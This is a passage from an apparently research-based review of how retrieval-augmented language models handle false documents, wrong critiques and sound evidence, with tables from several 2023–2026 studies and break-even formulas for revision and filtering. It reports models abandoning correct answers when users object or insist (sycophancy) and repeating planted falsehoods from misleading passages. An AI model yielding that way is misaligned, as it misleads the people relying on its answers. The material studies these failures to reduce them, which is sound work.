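In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt can make a model detect that its documents are wrong. They used a language model to corrupt the documents in 2,250 examples from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER in one of four ways. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer using several prompts.

The most elaborate prompt has five steps. The model gives the answer the document implies, gives the answer from its own knowledge, and compares the two. If they conflict, it finds the statement responsible and judges whether that statement contradicts established history or science. Then it gives a final answer. A simpler prompt tells the model to use the document but override it where it conflicts with established facts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

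| Corruption | No documents | Ordinary prompt | Told to override false documents | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names swapped | 43.7 | 58.4 | 79.3 | 88.0 |
| Logical contradictions | 40.7 | 56.0 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Dates shifted | 50.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Distracting evidence | 44.4 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| Average | 44.7 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 78.1 |

Even with the ordinary prompt, the corrupted documents were better than none. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the corruptions changed one statement and left other evidence for the right answer in place. The intact documents still gave 84.9%, about 22 points more than the corrupted ones. The harm rate can't be calculated from these averages, because they combine cases where the documents made a right closed-book answer wrong with cases where they corrected a wrong one.

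Both special prompts helped a great deal against swapped names and contradictions, but hardly at all against shifted dates and distracting evidence. This is probably because a slightly wrong date or a distracting passage doesn't contradict the model's existing knowledge. If so, these prompts would do little about neighbouring facts such as those about Beg and Arboletes.

The five-step prompt also made the model rely less on good evidence. With intact documents, its accuracy was only 67.2%, 17.7 points lower than with the ordinary prompt. With corrupted documents, its accuracy was 15.1 points higher. If *s* is the share of questions with corrupted documents, the prompt raises overall accuracy only when 15.1*s* is greater than 17.7(1 − *s*), or when *s* is above about 54%. Few developers would use a search system that returned corrupted documents that often. Chen and colleagues present the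 prompt as a way to study conflicts and don't recommend it for general use.

A revision system can do one of the five steps better, the one where the model states what it knows. In the prompt, the model does this after seeing the documents, so they may already have influenced it. A closed-book draft is written before the search, so it is a better record of what the model would have answered without the documents.

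What a model writes about a conflict may not determine its answer. Chen and colleagues inserted into the five steps a sentence in which the model declared that it would trust the document completely and that no conflict existed. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same sentence had little effect on three Claude models, although the five steps had raised their accuracy by 2 to 5 points. For those models, the written comparison may not have produced the gain, so developers shouldn't treat it as a reliable explanation of why a revision was accepted or rejected.

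In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 500 questions, each with a common misconception as its only document. One question was whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Accuracy was 15.0% with the ordinary prompt and 62.0% with the five steps. Some of the errors might have occurred even without the misleading documents, because the questions come from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong. Chen and colleagues didn't test the questions without a document.

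### How accurate the documents must be

Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how good the evidence has to be before it helps. Let *p* be the share of questions for which the document is right. Let *t* be the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when the document is true, and *f* the share of right answers that it loses when the document is false. If true documents never spoil a right answer, and false ones never correct a wrong answer, the correction rate and harm rate are

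*c* = *p* × *t*  and  *h* = (1 − *p*) × *f*

As before, *a* is the share of drafts that are right. Putting these rates into the break-even rule shows that the documents raise accuracy only if

*p* > *af* / [*af* + (1 − *a*)*t*]

For GPT-4o, *t* is 0.903 and *f* is 0.673. For Claude Opus, *t* is 0.901 and *f* is 0.415. The table gives the share of documents that must be right for the model to break even.

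| Share of drafts that are right | GPT-4o | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 41% |
| 80% | 75% | 65% |
| 95% | 93% | 90% |

When drafts are accurate, the documents must be nearly as accurate for revision to help. Claude Opus is more resistant to false documents, which lowers the required document accuracy considerably when drafts are 60% accurate but only slightly when they are 95% accurate.

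These figures assume that each question comes with one document, and that the document is equally likely to be right whether or not the model knows the answer. In practice, the questions a model gets wrong are often obscure, and good documents on them may be harder to find. The altered documents also included many wild errors, such as a dose ten times too high, and the models often rejected these errors. Mistakes in real documents are probably more believable on average, so the true requirement may be higher.

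## Yielding to a wrong critique and ignoring sound evidence

A model can respond to feedback wrongly in two ways. It may give up a right answer because a critique argues against it, which raises the harm rate, or keep a wrong answer that the evidence refutes, which lowers the correction rate. A low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other, because a model can avoid the first error by never changing its answer, or the second by changing it at every objection.

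A false document at least gives the model an apparent fact to consider, but a wrong critique may offer only an argument or simply say that the answer is wrong. Models abandon correct answers in response to both kinds of critique.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) measured how often models drop a right answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. They used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects. In one session, a model wrote an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong option. In a fresh session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, it received the argument, with only a remark that this reasoning supports another choice, and answered again. The prompt did not include any claim that the model had made a mistake or that a user disagreed.

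The table shows the percentage of right answers that each model gave up. The first two columns of figures average over all four argument lengths, and the other three cover only ten-sentence arguments.

| Model | Own argument | Own argument, labelled as its own | Own argument, ten sentences | Other models' arguments | Most effective argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
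| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 | 71.9 | 61.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0 | 24.0 | 20.7 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 28.1 |

Even the most resistant model changed more than one in six of its right answers. The length of the argument made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments changed 48.4% of right answers, and ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2%.

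All seven models yielded more often when the prompt presented the argument as their own from an earlier session. The average increase was 7.1 points, and the increase for Qwen3.5-4B was 18.7. Many revision systems use the same model as critic and reviser, so leaving out who wrote the critique is an easy precaution.

The model that faced the argument accounted for about 77% of the variation in these rates, and the model that wrote it accounted for 12%. A developer worried about wrong critiques should therefore look first at the model doing the revising. Strong models can still write persuasive arguments that are wrong. GPT-5.1 wrote 24% of the arguments in the last column, where an equal share among seven models would be 14%. That column probably overstates the danger, because Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the argument that had changed the most models' answers to each question and then reported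 its effect on the same models.

The rates also varied by subject, from 21% for elementary mathematics, where a model can redo the calculation, to 81% for moral disputes. The rate was 63% for MMLU's "global facts" subject and 69% for virology, which is a concern for systems that answer factual questions.

These results suggest values for *g*, the share of wrongly rejected right answers that the reviser then gets wrong. DeepVerifier, the critic for research agents, rejected about 21% of right answers. If its mistaken critiques were as persuasive as these arguments, the harm rate would be 0.208 × 0.175 = 3.6% with Qwen3.5-35B as the reviser, and 0.208 × 0.973 = 20% with Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures are rough, partly because Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, and models that reason before replying may keep more of their right answers. They also didn't test whether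 a good argument corrects a wrong answer, so some of the models that kept their right answers may resist good arguments too.

### Being told that the answer is wrong

A model may change its answer even when it is given no argument against it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Laban and colleagues asked ten models "are you sure?" after seven kinds of classification task. The models changed 46% of their answers.

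That figure combines good changes with bad ones. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, measured them separately for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA. They objected to each answer in four ways, such as claiming expertise or being upset, but never gave a reason. Qwen replaced 41.8% of its right answers with wrong ones, and Llama replaced 43.1%. They withdrew a further 1.4% and 8.2% of their right answers, respectively, without settling on another. The objections corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of wrong answers. At these rates, objecting to every answer would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 22% of the answers were right to begin with.

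Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tried to separate the effect of a critique from the effect of being told the answer is wrong. Their questions describe situations in which treating a correlation as a cause leads to the wrong answer. GPT-4o critiqued a model's reasoning without access to the right answer. One kind of critique pointed out causal mistakes, such as an overlooked common cause, and another had the same length and form but no causal vocabulary. Some prompts also told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was.

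The first three columns of figures below are for GPT-4 Turbo. We calculated the third, which shows how accuracy would change if a program gave the feedback on every answer, given that GPT-4 Turbo got 87.5% of answers right at first. The change is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers turned wrong | Change in accuracy | GPT-5.2: right answers turned wrong |
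|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5 | 6.1 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Told it was incorrect, no critique | 81.8 | 30.6 | −16.6 | 30.0 |
| Causal critique | 55.9 | 0.0 | +7.0 | 0.0 |
| Critique without causal vocabulary | 34.5 | 0.0 | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| Causal critique, told it was incorrect | 84.7 | 10.2 | +1.7 | 27.1 |
| Critique from the benchmark's own explanation, told it was incorrect | 89.4 | 6.1 | +5.8 | 14.3 |

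Telling GPT-4 Turbo that it was incorrect raised the share of wrong answers that the same kind of causal critique corrected from 55.9% to 84.7%. But it also made 10.2% of the right answers wrong, and since seven out of eight answers were right to begin with, these losses nearly cancelled the gain. DeepVerifier's retry prompt gives a similar cue by describing the rejected answer as wrong.

The evidence that a critique does no harm is weak. Each harm rate comes from about 49 right answers. Even if none of the 49 changed, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, which would cancel most of the 7-point gain. A repeat run with GPT-4 Turbo also found no changes among 49. An earlier test used 20 right answers per model. In that test, "Are you sure?" turned 20% of GPT-5.2's right answers wrong, compared with none in the later test. The earlier test also lists harm rates of 0.5% and 8% for critiques,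 which are impossible with 20 cases.

GPT-5.2's column needs even more caution. Its error rate on the same 1,360 questions rose from 3.7% to about 99% between February and April. Chang and Geng suspect that the service behind the model's name had changed. An error rate of 99% leaves only about a dozen right answers, so it is unclear where the 49 came from.

Chang and Geng conclude that the statement about an error, rather than the critique, causes the harm. This fits their own test, but in Nikeghbal and colleagues' test, arguments changed many right answers without any such statement. The results probably differ because Chang and Geng's critic lists weaknesses in the reasoning and leaves the conclusion open, while Nikeghbal and colleagues' arguments push for one particular wrong option. With the conclusion left open, a model that has a right answer can repair its reasoning and keep the answer.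 A critique in a revision system often both names an error, as Chang and Geng's critic does with weaknesses, and proposes a replacement, as Nikeghbal and colleagues' arguments do.

### Keeping a wrong answer with the evidence in view

The opposite error, ignoring sound evidence, is harder to study because a model that keeps a wrong answer may never have had adequate evidence. Pagadala and colleagues addressed this by holding the evidence fixed. They first asked four open models 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus without giving them any documents. Each question requires facts from several documents. When a model answered wrongly, they kept the question and replayed the wrong answer in a new conversation. After excluding questions for which they couldn't assemble suitable evidence, they had 1,843 question-model pairs covering 709 different questions.

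Each model then saw one of four kinds of evidence:

- No passages.
- Neutral passages, which were on the topic but came from irrelevant documents.
- Partial evidence, which came from relevant documents but did not contain the answer.
- Complete evidence, up to 3,000 words from the relevant documents, including a passage that contained the answer.

The wrong draft was either absent or worded in one of three ways. In two, the model had given it earlier, either tentatively ("My best guess is...") or flatly ("The answer is..."). In the third, a user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. Combining the kinds of evidence with the wordings gave 26,665 test conditions.

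The next table covers complete evidence. "Lost" counts questions a model answered correctly without the draft but not with it, and "gained" counts the reverse. Net changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | Right without the draft | Confident draft: lost / gained | Net | User insists: lost / gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 285 | 93.7% | 10 / 10 | 0.0 | 19 / 9 | −3.5 |
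| Nemotron-3-Nano | 523 | 73.2% | 102 / 18 | −16.1 | 179 / 7 | −32.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 542 | 96.5% | 7 / 1 | −1.1 | 14 / 1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | 94.9% | 17 / 7 | −2.0 | 67 / 5 | −12.6 |

Since every draft was wrong, these accuracies are correction rates under good conditions. Nemotron corrected 73% of its drafts when the draft was hidden, 57% when it had stated the draft confidently, and 40% when a user insisted on the draft answer. The other three models corrected more than 90% of the errors they had stated confidently. So a model can keep a wrong answer despite sound evidence, but current models don't generally do this.

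Each model answered only once per condition, so some of the changes are due to chance. Qwen3.5's ten losses and ten gains show roughly how much two runs can differ without any real effect. Nemotron's 102 losses against 18 gains are far outside that range.

The draft's wording strongly affected Nemotron. With complete evidence, it repeated the wrong answer in 7.5% of replies after a tentative draft, 27.5% after a confident one and 49.1% when a user insisted on it. A revision system could therefore present the draft as a guess. Omitting the draft might work even better when it is wrong, but including a correct draft may help the model keep the right answer.

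The two models that lost the most correct answers under insistence lost them in different ways. Of Nemotron's 179 lost answers, 166 became the answer the user insisted on. Of the 67 that gpt-oss lost, only 19 did, while 34 became a statement that it couldn't answer. An unnecessary "I can't tell" is less dangerous than a false answer, but the user still loses a correct one. The abstentions may come from the request rather than the pressure, since a model that can't confirm a claim may just say so. Insistence changed the speaker, the wording and the request at once. In a separate search experiment with identical wording, whether the user or the model had stated the wrong answer made no difference on average, although Qwen3.5 and Nemotron moved in opposite directions.

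### When the evidence falls short of an answer

Replies repeated a confident wrong draft much more often when the passages did not contain the answer. The table shows the percentages.

| Model | No passages | Neutral passages | Partial evidence | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 95.4 | 37.9 | 26.2 | 2.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 96.6 | 88.9 | 75.3 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.8 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 0.6 |
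| gpt-oss-120b | 71.6 | 63.0 | 35.9 | 3.0 |

A model given neutral passages can hardly be expected to find the right answer, but it could say that the passages don't settle the question. Across all the wordings, Gemma did so in 58% of its replies with neutral passages, and Nemotron in less than 1%. A confident draft made such replies less likely. Of the 383 questions on which Gemma abstained without a draft, it gave its old wrong answer to 160 when shown the draft. For a revision system this may be the more common problem, because searches often return passages that are on topic but don't answer the question.

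Even the complete evidence did not always clearly refute a wrong answer. Pagadala and colleagues required the passages to contain the correct answer, but not to prove every step leading to it. In a smaller study, they gave five models nine questions, each with short excerpts that settled it and a tentative wrong draft in the conversation. None of the 90 replies repeated the draft, and Nemotron was right in 16 of 18. The sample is small and the questions were hand-picked, but the result suggests that models sometimes seem stubborn because they have difficulty putting the evidence together.

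They also told the models to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and check it against the evidence. Nemotron got 29 of 72 answers right with this instruction and 31 without it. It abstained 13 times instead of 2 and gave fewer wrong answers. Half of the 72 prompts had only neutral excerpts, so abstaining more often on those is an improvement that the count of right answers doesn't measure.

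### Evidence that an agent finds but doesn't use

Search agents choose which documents to read, so a wrong answer can also go uncorrected because the agent never opens the page that refutes it. Pagadala and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool that listed five results at a time, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The agents could open any page and had up to 20 rounds. When the tool returned 20 results per search instead of five, the share of all answer-containing pages found by the searches rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

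They then tested two interventions on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, each with and without a wrong draft. In the first, the program put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46% of runs. In the second, the program put the decisive passage itself into the prompt, which raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage in the same place.

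Nemotron gained less mainly because it often failed to stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but searched until it ran out of rounds, then returned no answer, even when the program removed the search tool and asked for one. It was right in only 21 of the 51 runs, whereas without a search tool it had answered the same questions from the same passages correctly 89% of the time. The two set-ups placed the passage in different parts of the prompt, which may explain some of the gap. Of the 26 readable answers Nemotron gave after searching, 21 were right.

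A few of its answers failed only because the scoring program rejected bold type, and accepting them would raise the total from 21 to 25. Better retrieval wouldn't solve the larger problem. A program could stop searching once the prompt contains a decisive passage, but only if it can recognize that the passage is decisive.

### Whether curing one error worsens the other

The rate at which a model changes its answers does not distinguish correcting a mistake from yielding to a wrong critique, as Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. That rate alone therefore can't show whether training a model to stand by its answers has worked. *FIGS* (2026) counted changes of side in 55 conversations in which a user brought valid new evidence, and found 25. A separate judge accepted 14 of those changes and faulted the other 11, mostly because the first answer had already been right.

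Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two kinds of answer change separately. Unsupported yielding is the share of right answers that a model gives up when a user suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" without giving evidence. Rational updating is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after receiving a note with sound evidence.

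They tested four small models on TruthfulQA, PopQA (questions about lesser-known people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to verify) and AQuA (math word problems). The table shows the averages, in percent, before any special training.

| Model | Unsupported yielding | Updating, evidence as a reference note | Updating, same evidence as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
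| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Both Llama models abandoned correct answers under pressure without evidence more often than they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. All four models used the evidence less when it began with "I think". A revision system should therefore label its documents as reference material.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. One version of the training rewarded keeping right answers under pressure, another rewarded correcting wrong answers when given evidence, and a joint version used both sets of examples. The table shows percentage-point changes for Llama 3.1 8B, first in yielding, where a fall is good, and then in updating from a reference note, where a rise is good.

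| Questions | Trained against pressure | Trained to update | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 / +0.1 | +20.7 / +7.8 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 / +9.6 | −26.4 / +11.5 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 / −53.7 | +4.2 / −12.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.7 / +15.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

Training against pressure reduced yielding on all four sets, but on EX-FEVER it reduced updating by even more. Joint training avoided most of this loss and improved both behaviours on three of the four sets.

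Across all four models, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In 9 of those 12, updating fell for at least one of the two ways of presenting the evidence, though in one case by only 1.2 points. The four failures were all Qwen3-8B, which yielded little before the training and more after it on every set. Joint training reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in 10 of 16 cases. The trade-off can persist even then, as Ma and colleagues stress, but in their results, including examples of good updating made it much less severe.

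Training may have caused part of the large loss on EX-FEVER by removing reflexive switching that happened to give the right verdict, rather than by weakening the model's judgement. A claim can receive only a few verdicts, so a model that switches its verdict after any message would score high on both yielding and updating. Llama 3.1 8B came close to this before training, with 91% on yielding and 80% on updating. A test with irrelevant notes would show how much of the loss came from removing such switching, but Ma and colleagues used only notes that supported the right answer. A model that learned to accept every note would therefore score perfectly on their measure of updating but do badly with false documents.

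To find out why the two behaviours rise and fall together, Ma and colleagues scored individual neurons by how much each contributed to yielding and to updating. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both, depending on the model. They also measured the average shift that each kind of message causes in a model's internal activity. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.6 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones).

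But both measurements compare conversations with and without a second message, so some of the overlap may reflect only the presence of that message. Aamir and Bin Adil give a reason to suspect this. In the two small models they studied, a simple linear test of internal activity detected perfectly whether a user had objected, but was little better than chance at predicting whether the model was about to give way.

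Ma and colleagues also tried to control the behaviours separately by adjusting this activity while the model runs. They removed the part the two directions share, then adjusted the activity along what was left. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. With the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points and updating rose by 4.5. They tried this only on TruthfulQA and present it as a preliminary exploration.

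Differences between models given no extra training suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. Qwen3-8B yielded about a quarter as often as Llama 3.1 8B and still corrected nearly as many wrong answers when given evidence. Claude Opus had a similar advantage over GPT-4o in Wu and colleagues' test with true and false documents. A developer who can choose between models may therefore reduce harmful changes without further training, while losing few corrections.

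## Screening evidence before the model sees it

A developer who can't rely on the model to disregard bad evidence can try to remove that evidence first. A filter, usually a small model, checks the retrieved passages, and the reviser receives only those that pass. If none pass, the system can return the draft, search again or decline to answer. Removing misleading passages lowers the harm rate, but filters also discard some useful passages, which lowers the correction rate.

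### Checking that the passage supports the new answer

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, asked Llama 2 13B who plays Jason on the soap opera "General Hospital". Without documents, the model named the right actor. With a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett, it got the answer wrong. Their filter tries to catch such errors in three steps:

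1. The model answers the question twice, once without documents and once with a retrieved passage.
2. A small entailment model reads the passage and estimates the probability that it entails the second answer to the question.
3. If this probability is at least 0.5, the program returns the second answer. Otherwise it returns the first.

For questions with several steps, the model first answers a series of smaller questions, and the passages have to entail every intermediate answer too.

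This filter runs after the language model has read the passage, so the program withholds an answer rather than a document. This lets the filter test a particular answer. It also adds little computation to a system that drafts first, because the closed-book answer already exists.

The table shows scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets. Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA require facts from several articles. StrategyQA contains yes/no questions with unstated reasoning steps, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger can deadlift a black rhinoceros. The random passages are top search results for other questions.

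| Questions | No documents | Top Google result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |

The filter undid nearly all the damage from random passages. But with good search results, it also removed a third of the gain from retrieval on Natural Questions and two thirds on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, 83% of the questions had an entailment probability below one third, yet retrieval had raised accuracy on those questions by 12 points.

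Yoran and colleagues read 25 cases per dataset in which the entailment probability was low but the passage had led to a right answer. In about half of them, the entailment model was mistaken. In at least a third of the others, the answer was right although the passage didn't fully support it, perhaps because the language model had filled a gap from memory. A better entailment model would fix only the first problem.

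### What irrelevant text does to an answer

The same team examined 240 answers that automatic scoring had marked as right without retrieval and wrong with it. Half involved random passages and half involved low-ranked search results, which are usually closer to the topic. The passage had actually made the answer wrong in 73% of cases. On Natural Questions, between 22% and 34% of the answers marked wrong were acceptable ones that the scoring program had failed to recognize, so automatic scoring can overstate how often retrieval does harm.

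When the model answered Natural Questions incorrectly, it had often copied the wrong answer from the passage. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked result, but only 37% of the time when it was random, so irrelevant text can cause errors even when it doesn't contain the wrong answer.

Irrelevant text also affected how the model approached multi-step questions. When the model was given low-ranked results, 77% of its StrategyQA errors began with a bad intermediate question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 68% began with a wrong answer to an intermediate question.

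### Scoring documents before the model answers

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, moved the check ahead of the answer. A small model, the evaluator, scores each retrieved document against the question. The scores lead to one of three verdicts on the whole set:

- Correct: at least one document scores above an upper threshold. The program cuts the documents into strips of a few sentences, scores the strips and keeps the relevant ones.
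- Incorrect: every document scores below a lower threshold. The program discards them all and searches the web instead.
- Ambiguous: the scores fall in between. The language model receives both the trimmed documents and the web results.

With Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% with ordinary retrieval to 54.9%. When Yan and colleagues gave ordinary retrieval web results too, it reached 52.2%, so the extra searching explains only part of the gain.

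The trimming seems to have mattered more than the verdicts. Without trimming, accuracy fell to 49.8%, slightly below ordinary retrieval, whereas removing any one of the three verdicts lowered it by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The method increased the time per question from 0.36 to 0.51 seconds, excluding search time.

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) repeated the test with the same evaluator and a different small language model, Phi-3-mini. Accuracy on 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects rose from 51.4% with ordinary retrieval to 54.4%. Ordinary retrieval used only one document, so some of the gain may come from giving the model more text. Adding Wikipedia searches for the ambiguous cases improved accuracy on those questions from 19.3% to 23.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%, a drop the paper doesn't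 explain.

Yalavarthi also estimated how much each word contributed to the evaluator's score. In nine examples, the score depended mostly on whether names in the question matched names in the document. The evaluator gave a low score to a correct document for "Who directed Titanic?", possibly because its training data contained few film titles. On a set of school science questions, which seldom contain names, it classified the documents as ambiguous 88.3% of the time.

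Nine examples are very few, but the evaluator's training suggests the same conclusion. For PopQA, Yan and colleagues used the Wikipedia title of the question's subject to identify relevant passages, and they admit that such passages aren't always fully relevant. An evaluator trained this way learns to recognize the right person or thing, but it may not learn to check for the right fact. That would explain why its most common verdict on 40 questions about religion was "correct", even though only 2 of the 40 answers were right. Yalavarthi suspects that the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer.

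### When a filter pays

An invented example shows how a filter's two effects balance. Suppose that revision without a filter corrects 40% of wrong drafts and breaks 10% of right ones. A filter then removes 80% of misleading passages and 20% of useful ones. For simplicity, assume that each correction depends on one useful passage and each harmful change on one misleading passage, and that the system keeps the draft if the filter removes that passage.

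The correction rate *c* falls to 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%, and the harm rate *h* falls to 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*, in percentage points, where *a* is the share of drafts that are right.

| Share of drafts that are right | Change without the filter | Change with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24.0 − 4.0 = +20.0 | 19.2 − 0.8 = +18.4 |
| 90% | 4.0 − 9.0 = −5.0 | 3.2 − 1.8 = +1.4 |

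The filter lowers the score by 1.6 points when drafts are weak, because it blocks more corrections than harmful changes. When drafts are strong, it raises the score by 6.4 points, which is enough to make the revision step slightly useful instead of harmful.

More generally, let *b* be the share of misleading passages that the filter removes and *u* the share of useful ones. The filter raises accuracy if

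*b* × *a* × *h* > *u* × (1 − *a*) × *c*

where *c* and *h* are the rates without the filter. With the numbers above, it pays whenever more than half of the drafts are right.

The value of *b* depends on the kind of misleading evidence. A filter that recognizes off-topic pages may miss most passages about neighbouring facts. If it removes only 30% of the misleading passages, the harm rate is still 7%. When 90% of drafts are right, revision then lowers accuracy by 3.1 points rather than 5, which is still worse than not revising.

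### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

A passage can be on topic without containing enough information to answer the question, so some systems check whether the evidence is sufficient. In an early approach called Chain-of-Note, the model takes notes on the passages. *ThinkNote* (2024) prints a prompt for this method that tells the model to summarize five passages and discuss whether they are relevant. The model then answers from any relevant passages, or answers without considering the passages if none are relevant. This requires no separate filter, but the passages stay in the prompt, where they can still influence the answer.

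Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give a more exact test. Evidence is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Given one solved example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 test cases. It didn't need to be given the right answer, so a deployed system could use the same test.

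Joren and colleagues advise against having a system decline to answer whenever the evidence is insufficient, because leading models of the time still answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the models could answer without the evidence, and sometimes they combined a partial clue from it with information from their training or guessed between two options.

Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from two signals, the sufficiency verdict and the language model's confidence in its answer. The system declines to answer when an error looks too likely. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions, adding the verdict raised its accuracy on those questions by more than 5 points compared with using confidence alone. Adding the verdict made no difference for Gemma 27B on a harder dataset, where the model got only 18.4% of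 all questions right.

When the evidence is insufficient, a revision system can also keep the draft, which preserves any right answers the model already had, along with its wrong ones. Or it can search again, as FAIR-RAG does.

None of this screening tests whether the evidence is true. Joren and colleagues count a passage as sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong, because a deployed system doesn't have the correct answer to compare it with. Their test can flag passages that contradict each other, but a single false passage with a clear answer will pass.

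### Telling the model to abstain

The easiest safeguard is an instruction to abstain when the evidence is inadequate. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested it on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question came with five passages, none of which contained the answer in the "missing" version. For the "misleading" version, Setiawan took a passage with the right answer, replaced that answer with a wrong one, and added four passages without an answer. For example, one passage had the singer Tami Lynn's name replaced with Anne Archer's.

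When told to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% of the questions on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and dataset. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were right.

The table compares this instruction with four alternatives. The last two rows combine the instruction with a check that uses the model's closed-book answer. The program skips the check if the model isn't confident in that answer. The figures are percentages of questions answered, so lower is better in the first column and higher is better in the second.

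| Instruction or check | Misleading evidence | Sound evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Abstain if the evidence is insufficient | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Reason about sufficiency first, then decide | 37.8 | 78.5 |
| Also abstain if the new answer differs from the closed-book answer | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Also abstain if a passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 14.0 | 54.7 |

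Asking the models to reason first hardly helped. Setiawan explains that the instruction makes a model check whether it has enough information, and a misleading passage appears to supply enough. The basic instruction also led models to withdraw some answers despite having sound evidence, and 46% of those answers had been right.

Comparing the new answer with the closed-book one stopped most of the misleading answers, but it also made models abstain on half of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly from sound evidence. This is a serious problem for a revision system because a correction always differs from the draft, so the rule blocks every correction of a confident draft. The version that looks for a contradicting passage discarded fewer right answers, but it failed when the model's memory and the altered passage agreed on a wrong answer.

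Setiawan didn't test large models, so we can't tell from the results whether they would abstain more reliably. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a lone false sentence almost every time, but the prompt gave them no particular reason to abstain. Setiawan's figures also aren't harm rates. Without documents, the small models correctly answered only 12% of the questions used for the misleading version, so there were few correct drafts that the documents could make wrong.

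### What gets past a filter

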